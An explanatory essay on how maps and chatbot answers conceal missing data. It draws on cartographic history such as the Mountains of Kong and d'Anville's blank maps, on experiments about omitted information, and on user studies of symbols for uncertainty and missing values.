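# Showing readers what an AI system does not know: evidence from maps and from tests of AI answers

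## What is missing from an answer, and why do readers overlook it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask chatbots that run on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, things they used to look up in reference books and on maps. The chatbots answer in fluent prose, which reads much the same whether the model had thousands of reliable pages on the subject or almost none. An answer has thin support when the model had little or no reliable material to work from, either in its training text or in documents it fetched while answering. A signal is anything in the wording or layout of an answer or map that shows the reader that support is thin. Map-makers have needed signals for centuries, because surveyors never get everywhere, and they have devised symbols for unsurveyed ground.

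Suppose someone wants to know what trees grow in a courtyard in Berlin. An online tree map shows dots along the surrounding streets and bare background where the courtyard is. A chatbot might reply that it cannot tell, or it might reply that the courtyard has two mature limes and a horse chestnut, planted after the war, which give good shade in summer. The reader can see the blank on the map, even if it is hard to interpret, but the chatbot's description of the trees has no visible gap.

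### Four states behind one blank

The blank is hard to interpret because several quite different situations produce it.

| State | In the courtyard | On the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observed and present | A surveyor found a lime and recorded it | A dot |
| Observed and absent | A surveyor went in and found no tree | Blank |
| Not observed | No surveyor went in | Blank |
| Observed but withheld | A surveyor recorded a lime, and the city keeps private courtyards out of the public file | Blank |

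Only the unvisited courtyard is a data gap, meaning a place or item with no observations. A surveyor's finding of no trees is an observation. Uncertainty, by contrast, is doubt about a value that someone has given, such as when a tree recorded as a lime may really be a hornbeam.

The Berlin map is real and belongs to a project that encourages residents to water public trees. *Seeing what is not shown* (Hengesbach, McInerny and Porto de Albuquerque, 2022) redraws it to show what its data lack. The original looks clean, with one dot per tree, and nothing on it suggests that any tree is missing. The paper classifies cases by whether there is a tree and whether there are data. Data without a tree is emptiness, a tree without data is absence, and neither tree nor data is nothingness. A tree with data falls under in/completeness, because its record may have gaps. In the district studied, 1,436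 trees lacked one of nine attributes, such as age or height, and 18 lacked all nine.

When they laid the dots over satellite images, they saw trees without dots, but could not tell whether a given crown was an unrecorded public tree, a private tree or some other plant. Their table has no place for withheld data. Its "emptiness" also does not establish that a place has no trees, because the city's file lists trees but not spots where someone checked and found none. A reader who takes a blank to mean a treeless courtyard therefore assumes an observation that nobody made.

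Philosophers have argued over whether that reading comes from the map itself. In *Predication and cartographic representation*, Rescorla (2009) described an "Absence Intuition" that once a symbol appears somewhere on a map, its absence from another spot signifies that the feature is absent from the corresponding place. The sentence "There are mountains north of the river" stays true if there are also mountains to the south, but a map with mountain symbols only on the north side would then strike most people as inaccurate. Rescorla concluded that placing a marker on a map differs from applying a predicate to a name. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi had already built the intuition into a formal theory of map meaning, in which a map that colours some regions blue for sea is true only if those regions are sea and the rest are not. Casati has since compared maps to inventories, where leaving an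 item out is a mistake.

Ben Bronner rejected this view in a 2015 paper. Futility Closet's *Maps and Symbols* (2022), a short summary of Bronner's examples, includes a map that marks some national capitals and leaves out others. Nobody concludes that the remaining countries have no capital; the map is just incomplete. Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inference with maps* also reports Bronner's explanation, which separates what a map literally represents from what it conveys. A missing symbol represents nothing, but readers infer that, for example, an area has no mountain range because they assume a competent map-maker would have shown one. Elisabeth Camp, another philosopher whom Aguilera discusses, observed that this intuition is strong for general-purpose navigational maps and weaker for informal maps with a narrow purpose or less authority.

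Bronner's account seems better because it predicts the variation that Camp describes. A sketch map showing the way to a party omits most of the streets in town without misleading anyone. Casati could answer that such a sketch is not an inventory, but then readers need something outside the sketch to know which kind of map it is.

The account also applies to prose. If a customer asks about a drug's side effects and the pharmacist mentions nausea and headache, the customer concludes that a rash is not worth worrying about, because the pharmacist would have mentioned it. The answer did not rule out a rash, but the inference is reasonable when the speaker has reviewed what is known about the subject. A chatbot's reply encourages the same inference, even though the chatbot may have had no such information to review.

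### How a model writes across a gap

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It takes as input the question and everything it has written so far. From these it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

Here s_w is the score of token w, and the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. The system picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

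The scores come from training. In the first stage, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next in a document. Later stages adjust the numbers further to favour answers that human raters or automatic graders rate highly.

Because of the denominator, the probabilities always add up to one, so the system produces a next token however little the training text contained on the subject. Suppose a sentence begins "The bridge opened in", and a year counts as a single token. For a famous bridge, one year might get a probability of 0.95. For an obscure footbridge, forty different years might each get between 0.01 and 0.05. In both cases the system picks a year, and "1887" looks the same on the page. The grammar and tone can be right even when the year is wrong. The model has learned from millions of documents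 that a year belongs in that position, but the footbridge's opening year may have appeared in only one document or in none.

The even spread of probability over forty years is a sign that the model had little material to draw on. There are several ways to measure that spread, but the printed sentence leaves it out. A model can write "I don't know when it opened", and developers train models to do this. But like any other words, these appear when training has made them likely at that point, and a lack of material does not automatically make them likely.

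Retrieval means fetching documents for a model to use while it writes. The system turns the question into a search and adds the best few passages to the model's input along with the question. The model then continues that longer text exactly as before. This helps a great deal when a good document exists. A survey of the courtyard, for example, would make the right species far more probable than any other. But a search can only rank the documents it has, and it often returns the closest matches even when none of them contains the answer. For the courtyard, the top passage may be about the street outside. The model can then combine one fact from that passage with two from its training in a single sentence, and the reader can't tell which facts came from the passage.

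Statisticians do something similar when they impute data, filling a gap with an estimated value such as the average of neighbouring readings. In *Toward Systematic Considerations of Missingness in Visual Analytics*, Sun, Ma and colleagues warn that imputation can give a false impression of completeness. They also point out that anyone who imputes must first have realised that something was missing. An analyst who fills the empty cells in a table can therefore shade them grey. A language model starts with no such table. It produces a guessed year by the same operation as a documented one, so there is no list of guesses to shade. The guessed year is more like what Sun and colleagues call disguised missing data, as when someone protects their privacy by leaving an online form's default birthday in place, so that the field is filled but their real birthday is missing.

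Sun and colleagues also give an example of how layout can hide a gap. Suppose an analyst records which members of one group have links to which members of another. In a grid with a row for each person in one group and a column for each person in the other, every missing link is a white cell. In a list of linked pairs, the missing links take up no space, and a reader may never think of them. Prose can hide gaps in the same way. A paragraph on a drug has no reserved place for its effect on pregnant women, so a model can omit the subject without leaving a visible gap. Sun and colleagues argue from examples here and did not test readers.

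### What people do with half the facts

The experiments most directly relevant to omitted items predate chatbots by decades. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree showed why a car might not start. The same researchers presented the design and figures again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

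One group of college students saw the full tree, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for. A person who kept the missing causes in mind would add their share to "all other problems". With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, that category should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%. Students who saw this tree put it at 14.0%, and they attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% in the group that saw the full tree.

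Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years in the trade.

| Who saw a cut tree | Branches removed | "Other" with full tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated | Part of the adjustment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
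| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. The last column, which divides the actual rise by the rise that was due, shows the mechanics doing a little better than that. On the same cut tree, they made about two fifths of the adjustment and the students about a sixth. The groups were small, so this difference should be treated with caution, but a later experiment had a similar result. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still failed to adjust completely. Expertise seems to shrink the effect without removing it. This is a problem for chatbots because people tend to consult them on subjects they do not know well.

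A general warning was not enough in the original study. The instructions told participants that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities, and the diagram had a labelled branch for whatever was left, but participants still greatly underestimated how much was missing. A second study found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a tree with causes removed judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

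In a more recent experiment, participants got no such warning, and those who saw only half the arguments did not feel that anything was missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, recruited Americans online and kept 1,261 who passed an attention check. Everyone read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, then advised whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side.

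Some people in each one-sided group then rated the information they had received on a five-item scale that covered qualities such as relevance, quantity and trustworthiness. Their ratings were almost identical to the control group's, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022), and they felt just as competent to decide. But their advice was very different. In the control group, 55% recommended merging. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against. In an exploratory comparison, people who had read only one side were also somewhat more confident in their advice, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for the control group.

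Encouragingly, one of the study's five predictions failed. Gehlbach and colleagues expected first impressions to stick even after they gave the remaining participants a second article containing the arguments they had missed. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that the final recommendations were indistinguishable overall from the control group's. Average confidence also fell from 71 to 67, so people could use the missing arguments once they had them. The researchers suspect that this was easier because the school was fictitious and nobody started with a strong opinion about it.

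Gehlbach and colleagues raise the objection that their main result is trivial, since the participants had no way of knowing that anyone had held arguments back. They reply that people outside the laboratory are usually in the same position. The reply is fair, but the experiment measures only what happens with no signal, so it cannot show how readers would have responded to a line saying that the article left out the case for the other side. The fault-tree studies come closer to testing a signal, although a vague one.

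Outside the laboratory, feeling informed is a poor guide to being informed, though not a useless one. *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment* surveyed 1,446 European cancer patients, and 70.4% of those who answered the question felt they had received enough information about their treatment options. Among the 985 patients who answered both this question and one about combining treatments, 254 (25.8%) felt well enough informed but reported that their oncologist had never discussed combinations. Patients who felt informed were more likely to have had the discussion, though the association was modest. The survey relies on patients' memories, and a combination may not have suited all of them, so one in four is only a rough estimate of how many lacked relevant information without realizing it.

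### How to judge a signal

Readers' own sense of certainty is unlikely to make up for a signal that an answer lacks, because people are poorly calibrated when they feel most certain. A person or system is well calibrated when stated confidence matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence turn out true. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. They were reasonably well calibrated at odds of 3 to 1 or lower, but they were right only 73% of the time at 100 to 1 and 90% of the time at a million to one. A second group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, did only somewhat better.

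Even if a system were well calibrated, readers might not know which of its claims to check. A chatbot that attached "70%" to every claim and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its true and false claims would all carry the same number.

A signal must pass through four stages to be useful, and a test can measure each one separately. First, the reader notices the signal, which an experimenter can check by tracking eye movements or by asking afterwards what was on the page. Second, the reader understands it, and can say, for example, that a grey patch means nobody looked, not that people looked and found nothing. Third, the reader acts on it by opening a source, lowering an estimate or postponing a choice. Fourth, the reader makes a better decision than they would have made without it.

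Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The students with the cut fault trees certainly noticed "all other problems", because they had to write a number beside it, and the instructions explained what it was for. They acted on it a little, but their estimates were still badly wrong.

Readers can make two kinds of error at the last stage. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a reader accepts them all. The reader makes 20 errors, all of them over-reliance. If a signal then leads the reader to reject 30 answers, 15 wrong and 15 right, over-reliance drops from 20 cases to 5, but there are 15 new cases of under-reliance and the total is still 20. A study that measured only over-reliance would show a large improvement. Whether the reader is better off depends on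 how much harm each kind of error does. With drug doses, wrongly accepting one is usually much worse than wrongly rejecting one and asking a pharmacist.

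## How have map-makers shown what they did not know?

A map-maker has to decide which travellers to trust, and can trust them too much or too little, just as a reader can with the finished map. Two eighteenth-century maps of Africa are examples. On one, the English geographer James Rennell drew a mountain range that did not exist. On the other, the French geographer Jean-Baptiste Bourguignon d'Anville removed features that earlier maps had shown and left the space blank.

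### The Mountains of Kong

Rennell compiled his map in 1798 to illustrate the travels of the Scottish explorer Mungo Park in West Africa. Park had reported very distant mountains in the kingdom of Kong. Bassett and Porter (1991), in *‘From the Best Authorities’*, suggest that these may have been isolated hills a little over 200 metres high. Rennell drew a mountain chain that extended east beyond where Park had travelled. The chain supported his theory that the Niger flowed east into inland lakes, because mountains would have kept the river from reaching the Gulf of Guinea. The Niger actually turns south beyond Timbuktu and reaches the Gulf with no mountains in its way.

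Rennell's map did contain signs of uncertainty. *Improvements in Geography* (Library of Congress, 2023) describes how he left large areas blank, credited many place names to their sources and marked Park's route with a double line of dots. He wrote beside the supposed sources of the Nile that the information came from Ptolemy, who lived in the second century, and "the Arabian Geographers". Anyone who followed the dots could see that the mountain range extended well beyond Park's travels. But Bassett and Porter note that the white space south of the range made it look higher and more of a barrier.

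Someone copying a map could include the mountains and leave out the dots. Bassett and Porter found forty maps from 1798 to 1892 that show and name the range. Its length varies from 525 km to 3,950 km, with an average of 1,874 km, and its average position is about 115 km further south on maps made after 1850 than on earlier ones. Such disagreement is a good sign that nobody had measured the range, but someone who owned only one atlas would not have seen it.

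Doubters tended to adjust the range rather than remove it. James MacQueen, who argued that the Niger flowed into the Atlantic, drew a gap in the mountains on a map of 1820. Richard and John Lander followed the river to the sea in 1830, which disproved the theory that the mountains had supported, yet the 3,950 km version dates from 1848. According to Princeton University Library's *Evolution of the Map of Central, East & West Africa*, later explorers thought they were confirming what others had already seen. Bassett and Porter attribute the error's persistence to the public's belief that map-makers care about accuracy and follow scientific procedures. The range began to disappear from maps only after a French officer, Louis-Gustave Binger, crossed the region in 1887–89 and reported that it was not there.

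### D'Anville's white paper

D'Anville's 1749 map of Africa looks far emptier than the one that Nicolas Sanson, another royal geographer in Paris, published in 1650. Maps of Sanson's time were full of rivers, mountains, kingdoms and cities. *Mapping, Remapping and Unmapping* (Podolsky, 2026) explains that D'Anville wanted contemporary evidence for each feature and left an area blank when he could not confirm what was there. On his earlier map of the Guinea coast, from 1729, he wrote a note north of the Asante kingdom that reads, in translation, "We have no knowledge whatsoever of what is beyond these lands". The note prevents readers from mistaking unknown land for empty land, as they could if the area were simply left blank.

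Hellström (2024), in *A New New World*, disputes the view, long held by historians, that the blanks on maps of Africa were a product of better science. Blanks were already common on maps of the Americas, but using them for a part of the Old World that Europeans had mapped for centuries was new. In a companion essay, *The Biggest, the Most Blank of the World’s Blank Spaces*, Hellström (2024) adds that the geographers who introduced these blanks had no better surveys than their predecessors. They never went to Africa, and worked from other people's reports and maps. They also kept disputed features when they found the source credible. D'Anville did this with the Niger, and drew its course wrongly. A nineteenth-century writer cited by Bassett and Porter suspected that the controversy over the river was too important for a geographer of d'Anville's standing to leave it out.

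*Unmapping Africa*, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's report on Hellström's project, says that the geographers generally believed accounts of the northern interior but increasingly doubted those of the south. It remains an open question whether the reason was prejudice against Black Africans, against oral testimony or against both.

Hellström's evidence is strong against the idea that the blanks came from new measurements. It is weaker against the more modest claim that d'Anville applied a stricter rule than Sanson and sometimes broke it. Either way, besides the three situations that can leave a blank on the Berlin tree map, a blank on d'Anville's map could mean that someone had reported a town there and he did not believe it. A reader could discover this only by comparing the map with an older one.

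### Inhabited land that looked empty

Blanks also had political uses. In *Maps, Knowledge, and Power* (1988; reprinted in Henderson and Waterstone's *Geographic Thought*, 2009), the map historian J. Brian Harley argued that maps influence society as much through their omissions, which he called silences, as through what they show. Surveyors working for English landowners in seventeenth-century Ireland sometimes left the cabins of the native Irish off otherwise accurate maps. A 1751 map of Virginia by Joshua Fry and Peter Jefferson gives the impression that Europeans had always lived there. Harley read the "Indian nations" it does show as signposts for future colonial expansion.

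Harley thought that some silences were not deliberate, and discussed these as "unconscious" distortions. Quinn's *Geographies of Empty Spaces on Print and Digital Reference Maps* summarises two explanations for the missing Indigenous place names on colonial maps: the map-makers did not know the geography, or they wanted the land to look available for settlement. The two could also reinforce each other. The Leventhal Map & Education Center describes "ignorance propping up a convenient fiction of emptiness", citing a sixteenth-century map of north-eastern North America by Giovanni Battista Ramusio. A large part of the map is blank and labelled "Parte Incognita" ("unknown part"), though Ramusio knew that people lived on the continent and the map shows them hunting and dancing.

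Harley's evidence comes mostly from the maps themselves, so it shows little about what their readers concluded. Some readers understood the blanks. Joseph Conrad, whom Hellström quotes, remembered putting a finger on the blank middle of Africa in 1868, when he was about ten, and saying "When I grow up I will go there." He took the white space to be unexplored, and found it inviting for that reason. Empires also did not depend on blanks. Binger's maps corrected the error about the Kong range, and Bassett and Porter say that his work contributed substantially to French empire-building. In 1893 he became the first colonial governor of Ivory Coast.

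A narrower version of Harley's argument holds despite these objections. A blank lets a reader mistake inhabited land for empty land, whatever the map-maker intended. This is also true of current maps. Quinn looked for areas consistently left empty on six maps of Washington State, including those of Google, Microsoft and National Geographic, then checked them against satellite images, ownership records and visits. Much of this "empty" land was in heavy use, supplying cities with food, electricity and building materials or taking their waste.

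### Eight ways to draw missing data

Because blank space on a map can mean many things, Robinson (2019) argued in *Representing the Presence of Absence in Cartography* for giving missing data its own symbol. Maps usually leave places with missing data blank and only rarely give them a special colour. Yet the gap may be the most important thing on the map. After a disaster, for example, a map of tweets draws attention to places where people are posting, but the worst-hit place may be one where people have stopped posting. Robinson argued that people perceive absence differently from other qualities of data, and proposed static and dynamic techniques for drawing attention to it.

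Suppose a map shades counties darker blue for higher asthma rates, and one county has sent no figures. The table describes how each of the eight static techniques might show that county and how a hurried reader could misread it. The last column shows how many of 61 papers used each technique, according to *Is There Consistency in Visualising Missing Data?*, a 2026 review by Polat Kayali, Basiri and Solomon.

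| Technique | The county with no figures | Possible misreading | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | White, perhaps with an outline | No asthma | 14 |
| Hue | A colour from outside the scale, such as purple | One more category of result | 43 |
| Saturation | A dull blue, close to grey | A middling rate | 7 |
| Value | A lighter or darker blue | A low or high rate | 6 |
| Transparency | A thin blue with the background showing through | A low rate | 15 |
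| Blur | Soft edges or a smeared fill | A fault in the printing or the screen | 8 |
| Texture | Hatching or dots | A kind of terrain, such as marsh | 8 |
| Shadow | Shading that makes the county look raised or sunken | High ground, or emphasis | 1 |

Value, meaning how light or dark a colour is, is a particularly poor choice for showing missing data on this map because it already represents the asthma rate. On a map that used different hues for different political parties, value could show missing data, but another hue might be mistaken for a party. The best symbol for missing data therefore depends on which visual properties the map already uses.

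Robinson applied the techniques to real data, mapping patterns of blight across parcels of land in a Detroit neighbourhood. But Robinson's "absence" covers both houses recorded as abandoned and houses with no record at all, and a map that used one symbol for both would hide the difference. Robinson did not test whether readers notice or understand the symbols, and left their evaluation to future research. Other researchers have since tested some of the symbols on readers.

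Polat Kayali and colleagues concluded that, although one approach dominates, there is no clear standard or consensus. About 70% of the papers use hue, but the count does not distinguish purple from grey or red, so those papers may use different colours. The eight counts add up to 102, so many papers used more than one technique. Hue's popularity is consistent with Robinson's remark that special colours are rare, because the review included only work that set out to show missing data. Its search terms also included "uncertainty", so some of the papers may be about doubtful values rather than gaps. The researchers plan to run a user study next.

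### On the data or beside it

Whatever symbol map-makers use for uncertainty, they must also decide whether to place it on the data or beside it, and whether to change the symbol that shows the data or add a separate one. Seafloor maps are useful for comparing these options because most of the seafloor is still unmeasured.

GEBCO, the General Bathymetric Chart of the Oceans, is an international programme that publishes a model giving depths throughout the ocean. The latest version, described in GEBCO's *Gridded bathymetry data* (2026), divides the globe into cells 15 arc-seconds across, or about 460 metres at the equator. But on 20 April 2026 GEBCO's partner project Seabed 2030 (2026) announced that only 28.7% of the ocean floor, about 104 million square kilometres, had been mapped. For most of the rest, the model's depths are estimated rather than measured. Surveys added almost five million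 square kilometres in the past year, and at that rate mapping the remainder would take about half a century.

A seafloor map could fade the colour of every cell whose depth is estimated. This would alter the data symbol itself, so readers would see that a depth was estimated whenever they looked it up. But seafloor maps often use paler blue for shallower water, so a faded trench might look like a shallow shelf. Hatching the estimated cells would also put the signal on the data, but as an added symbol that leaves the blue unchanged. Electronic nautical charts overlay their reliability ratings in a similar way. However, hatching would cover more than two thirds of the ocean, making the ridges and trenches beneath hard to see.

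Altering a symbol also works only where the map has one. A map-maker can fade the colour of an estimated cell on the seafloor, but the unvisited courtyard in Berlin has no dot to alter, so the map-maker has to add something there, such as a grey patch.

GEBCO publishes its grid of depths with a second grid, the Type Identifier Grid, which has a code for each cell that records where the depth came from. Code 11 means that a ship measured the depth with a multibeam echo-sounder, which sends out a fan of sound pulses and times their echoes. Code 40 means that the depth is an estimate guided by satellite data on gravity, which is slightly stronger over an undersea mountain because of the mountain's extra mass. Code 41 means that an algorithm interpolated the depth from other values. GEBCO groups the codes into direct measurements, indirect measurements and unknown sources. In part of the Pacific,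 the measured depths form thin lines along the tracks of ships, and estimates fill the spaces between them.

Both grids remain easy to read, and users can choose how to combine them. Someone planning a cable route could blank out every estimated cell, while a teacher who wants a picture of the ocean floor could keep them all. But the grids are separate files, so anyone who downloads only the depths gets a seafloor that looks complete, with no sign of which parts are estimates, much as a copyist could take Rennell's mountains without the dotted line.

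The second grid is also only as accurate as the records used to make it. GEBCO received some regions as finished grids that already combined soundings with interpolated values. It cannot separate the two, so it gives the cells in these grids the code 70, for a "pre-generated grid", and warns that the whole region may appear to have been mapped.

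## Which signs of missing data do readers understand and use?

Robinson's eight techniques and GEBCO's second grid depend on guesses about readers, for example that they will take a hatched county to be unmeasured or will open the second file. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have tested guesses like these by giving people maps and graphs with different signs and recording what they do, and several of the guesses have turned out to be wrong.

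### Beside the data or on it

Edwards and Nelson (2001), in *Visualizing Data Certainty*, tested whether a sign of uncertainty works better next to the data or built into the symbols. Eighty geography students saw maps on which larger circles stood for larger numbers. One design had a sentence in the legend saying where the data were less certain, and another showed this with shading on a small extra map. The other two designs made either the fill of the circles or just the outline lighter where the data were less certain.

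In the first experiment, students studied each map for 15 seconds, turned the page, and marked on an outline map where the numbers were highest and where the data were most certain. They found the highest numbers with every design. They left the certainty question blank most often with the legend sentence, a little less often with the small extra map, and least often when the circles themselves had changed. In the second experiment, they studied each map for 30 seconds and answered multiple-choice questions from memory. Their answers about certainty were least accurate with the legend sentence, and students were least confident in those answers. They answered questions about the numbers roughly equally well with all four designs, so changing the circles did not make the maps harder to read.

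These students had just heard an explanation of data certainty and practised answering questions about it, so ordinary readers would probably miss the legend sentence more often. But a sentence is a clumsy way to describe a pattern that varies across a region, and the students had to remember it under time pressure. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a short note saying that one county sent no figures.

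Edwards and Nelson expected lighter fills to work better than lighter outlines because fills are more striking and map-makers use them more often. The outlines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Symbols that look like doubt

*Visual Semiotics & Uncertainty Visualization* (MacEachren, Roth and colleagues, 2012) tested which property of a symbol should change to show uncertainty. The 72 participants studied or worked with geographic data. Each screen showed three symbols in a column, with the top one labelled "uncertain" and the bottom one "certain", and participants rated how logical the series was from 1 to 7. The first round tested eleven visual properties one at a time and showed each series in both orders.

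| Property | Average rating | What participants took to mean "less certain" |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzziness | Above 5 | Fuzzier |
| Location | Above 5 | Further from the centre |
| Value | Above 5 | Lighter |
| Arrangement | 4 to 5 | Less orderly |
| Size | 4 to 5 | Smaller |
| Transparency | 4 to 5 | More obscured |
| Saturation, hue, orientation, shape | Below 4 | Neither direction made sense |

The written results do not classify the eleventh property, grain (the coarseness of a pattern). The result for saturation was surprising because researchers had often recommended it as an intuitive sign of uncertainty. Direction also mattered, because people who found it logical for a lighter symbol to mean "less certain" did not find it logical for a darker one to mean the same.

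The rest of the experiment covered nine more specific kinds of uncertainty, such as whether a date is precise or whether the source of a measurement is trustworthy. For these, MacEachren and colleagues compared abstract symbols with pictures, including a smiley face, a traffic light and an hourglass. The pictures averaged 5.13 and the abstract symbols 4.98. The difference was statistically significant overall, but for only one of the nine kinds when each was tested separately.

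Labels on the screen marked which end of the series was uncertain, so participants did not have to work out what a symbol meant. The ratings show which symbols suit the idea of uncertainty once they have been explained. They do not show whether a reader who sees a fuzzy dot without an explanation would think of uncertainty or assume a printing fault.

The second experiment came closer to real map reading. Thirty people with similar backgrounds each completed 240 trials. In each trial, a legend first showed three symbols in order of certainty. A simple map then showed two regions, each with nine of these symbols, and the participant had to click on the region that was less certain overall. In an easy trial, seven of the nine symbols in one region were the least certain kind, and seven in the other were the most certain kind. In harder trials, the two regions had more similar mixes of symbols.

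Readers were about equally accurate overall with pictures and abstract symbols. They answered faster with abstract symbols, taking 3.1 seconds per answer compared with 3.8 for pictures, although pictures were faster for three of the nine kinds of uncertainty. Fuzziness and value, which were both rated highly in the first experiment, did not differ reliably in accuracy or speed.

The maps in this experiment showed only uncertainty. MacEachren and colleagues list as an open question which symbols work when the same symbol must also show the data. An earlier experiment by Schweizer and Goodchild (1992), described by Edwards and Nelson, suggests that combining the two may confuse readers. Its maps used color saturation for the data and color value for certainty, but readers did not keep them separate. They assumed that darker meant more, and so misread the maps.

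### Why hue fails one test and suits another

Hue scored below 4, yet it is by far the most common sign for missing data in the papers that Polat Kayali and colleagues reviewed. The map-makers in those papers had a different task, so using hue was not necessarily a mistake.

MacEachren and colleagues tested ordered scales, which work only if readers can see that one symbol marks more doubtful data than another. The order is obvious with light and dark or blurred and sharp symbols, but with purple and orange ones readers have to keep checking the legend.

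A "no data" label only has to show that a county is not on the map's scale. Hue helps with this because it has no natural order. On a map that shades asthma rates from pale to dark blue, an orange county does not look as if it has a higher or lower rate than its neighbours. A blurred blue county, however, looks as if somebody measured its rate badly, when nobody measured it.

The ratings are therefore evidence about signs for uncertainty, but they provide almost no evidence about which sign to use for missing data. A map with both uncertain and missing rates probably needs a different sign for each, but none of the experiments described here tested such a map.

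### A well-marked guess

Many graphs show estimates in place of missing values and mark them in some way. In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) studied how the filling and the marking affect readers. Their graphs showed 60 values, the number of tweets in each minute of an hour. They deleted none, 10%, 20% or 30% of the values at random, then filled the gaps with zeros, with the average of the remaining values, or by interpolation, which places each estimate on a straight line between its neighbours.

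The study compared seven line graph designs. Two coloured the estimated points, and one of these also coloured the lines joining them. Two used hollow points, and one of these also faded the lines. Two put error bars on the estimated points, one with the graph line running through them and the other with the line broken around them. The last left a gap where values were missing. A tutorial told participants that some values were guesses and explained how each design marked them.

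In the averaging task, 64 people judged whether the first or second half-hour had more tweets on average. They also rated how complete and reliable the data were, and Song and Szafir combined the two ratings into a perceived-quality score from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for four of the designs and the three ways of filling gaps.

| | Perceived quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | |
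| Error bars, line connected | 4.53 | 76.5% |
| Coloured points and lines | 4.30 | 77.0% |
| Error bars, line broken | 3.85 | 76.0% |
| Gap left open | 3.60 | 74.0% |
| **Filling** | | |
| Interpolated | 4.43 | 81.2% |
| Average | 4.24 | 76.5% |
| Zeros | 3.77 | 70.6% |

The designs changed perceived quality by almost a full point, but the small differences in accuracy between them could easily have been due to chance. When missing values were filled in with sensible estimates, people gave more correct answers and rated the graphs more highly.

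Marking a value as an estimate may not make readers careful. Both kinds of error bar marked a value as a guess, but when the line ran smoothly through the guess, the graph scored higher for quality than one that showed a gap. Even when the guess was a false zero, graphs with connected error bars scored 4.09, compared with 3.77 for zero-filled graphs in general, although people answered correctly only 69% of the time. The error bar seems to have made these graphs look more carefully made without making them easier to read correctly. Its length did not help either, because it showed how much the recorded values varied, not how far off the estimate was likely to be.

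Song and Szafir suspected that connected error bars could keep perceived data quality high while the real quality falls, and they left this for further testing. They also pointed out that lowering trust is not always the goal, because a sign that makes readers distrust a very accurate estimate leads them to rely on it too little. This is a fair reason to mark good estimates gently, but the connected error bars also raised trust in the zeros.

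When people averaged values, the design mattered more on bar charts than on line graphs. In the bar-chart task with 80 people, accuracy was 83.2% when missing values had coloured bars and 81.5% when they had ordinary bars with error bars, but 76.4% when their bars were left out and 75.4% when their bars had dashed outlines. These differences were statistically significant. One possible reason for the larger effect is that a missing bar looks exactly like a bar of height zero. Song and Szafir also suggested that faint or absent bars break up the row, so people average it in separate groups. For judging trends, the design made no reliable difference to accuracy with either kind of graph.

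### When the missing values are not typical

Song and Szafir deleted values at random, so someone who ignored the gaps would still have got roughly the right average. Gaps in real data are often more misleading. If the poorest households are the least likely to answer an income survey, the average of the answers will be too high, and collecting more answers in the same way will not correct it.

Sarma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations of Data Missing At Random*, made this criticism of the earlier work and designed an experiment to address it. Each scatterplot had 50 points in two coloured groups, with 30% or 50% of the points missing one of their two coordinates. One group was more likely to lose points than the other, so leaving out the incomplete points skewed the picture. The 202 participants estimated averages and drew trend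 lines. Each person saw one of six versions:

- no estimates, with the incomplete points left out;
- a hollow circle at the estimated position;
- a circle with a bar showing a 95% confidence interval;
- a curve showing how likely each position was;
- a band that faded as positions became less likely;
- an animation that moved the missing points between 50 possible positions, changing every 0.4 seconds.

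Everyone was told how much data was missing, including people who saw no estimates. An example screen also splits the 26% of data that was missing into 8% in the cyan group and 18% in the orange. People could have corrected for this by shifting their answer for the average towards the orange points, but those who saw no estimates showed the largest bias, consistently putting the average too low. As with the fault trees, telling people that something was missing did not lead them to correct for it adequately.

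Every version that showed estimates reduced this bias, with at least a 95% probability of improvement for each in the statistical model. With confidence intervals, the bias may have disappeared. But with each sign of uncertainty, answers probably varied more from person to person and from trial to trial than they did without any estimates. Plain hollow circles reduced the bias without this added variation. A hurried analyst might do best with hollow circles, while a large group whose answers will be averaged might do better with confidence intervals.

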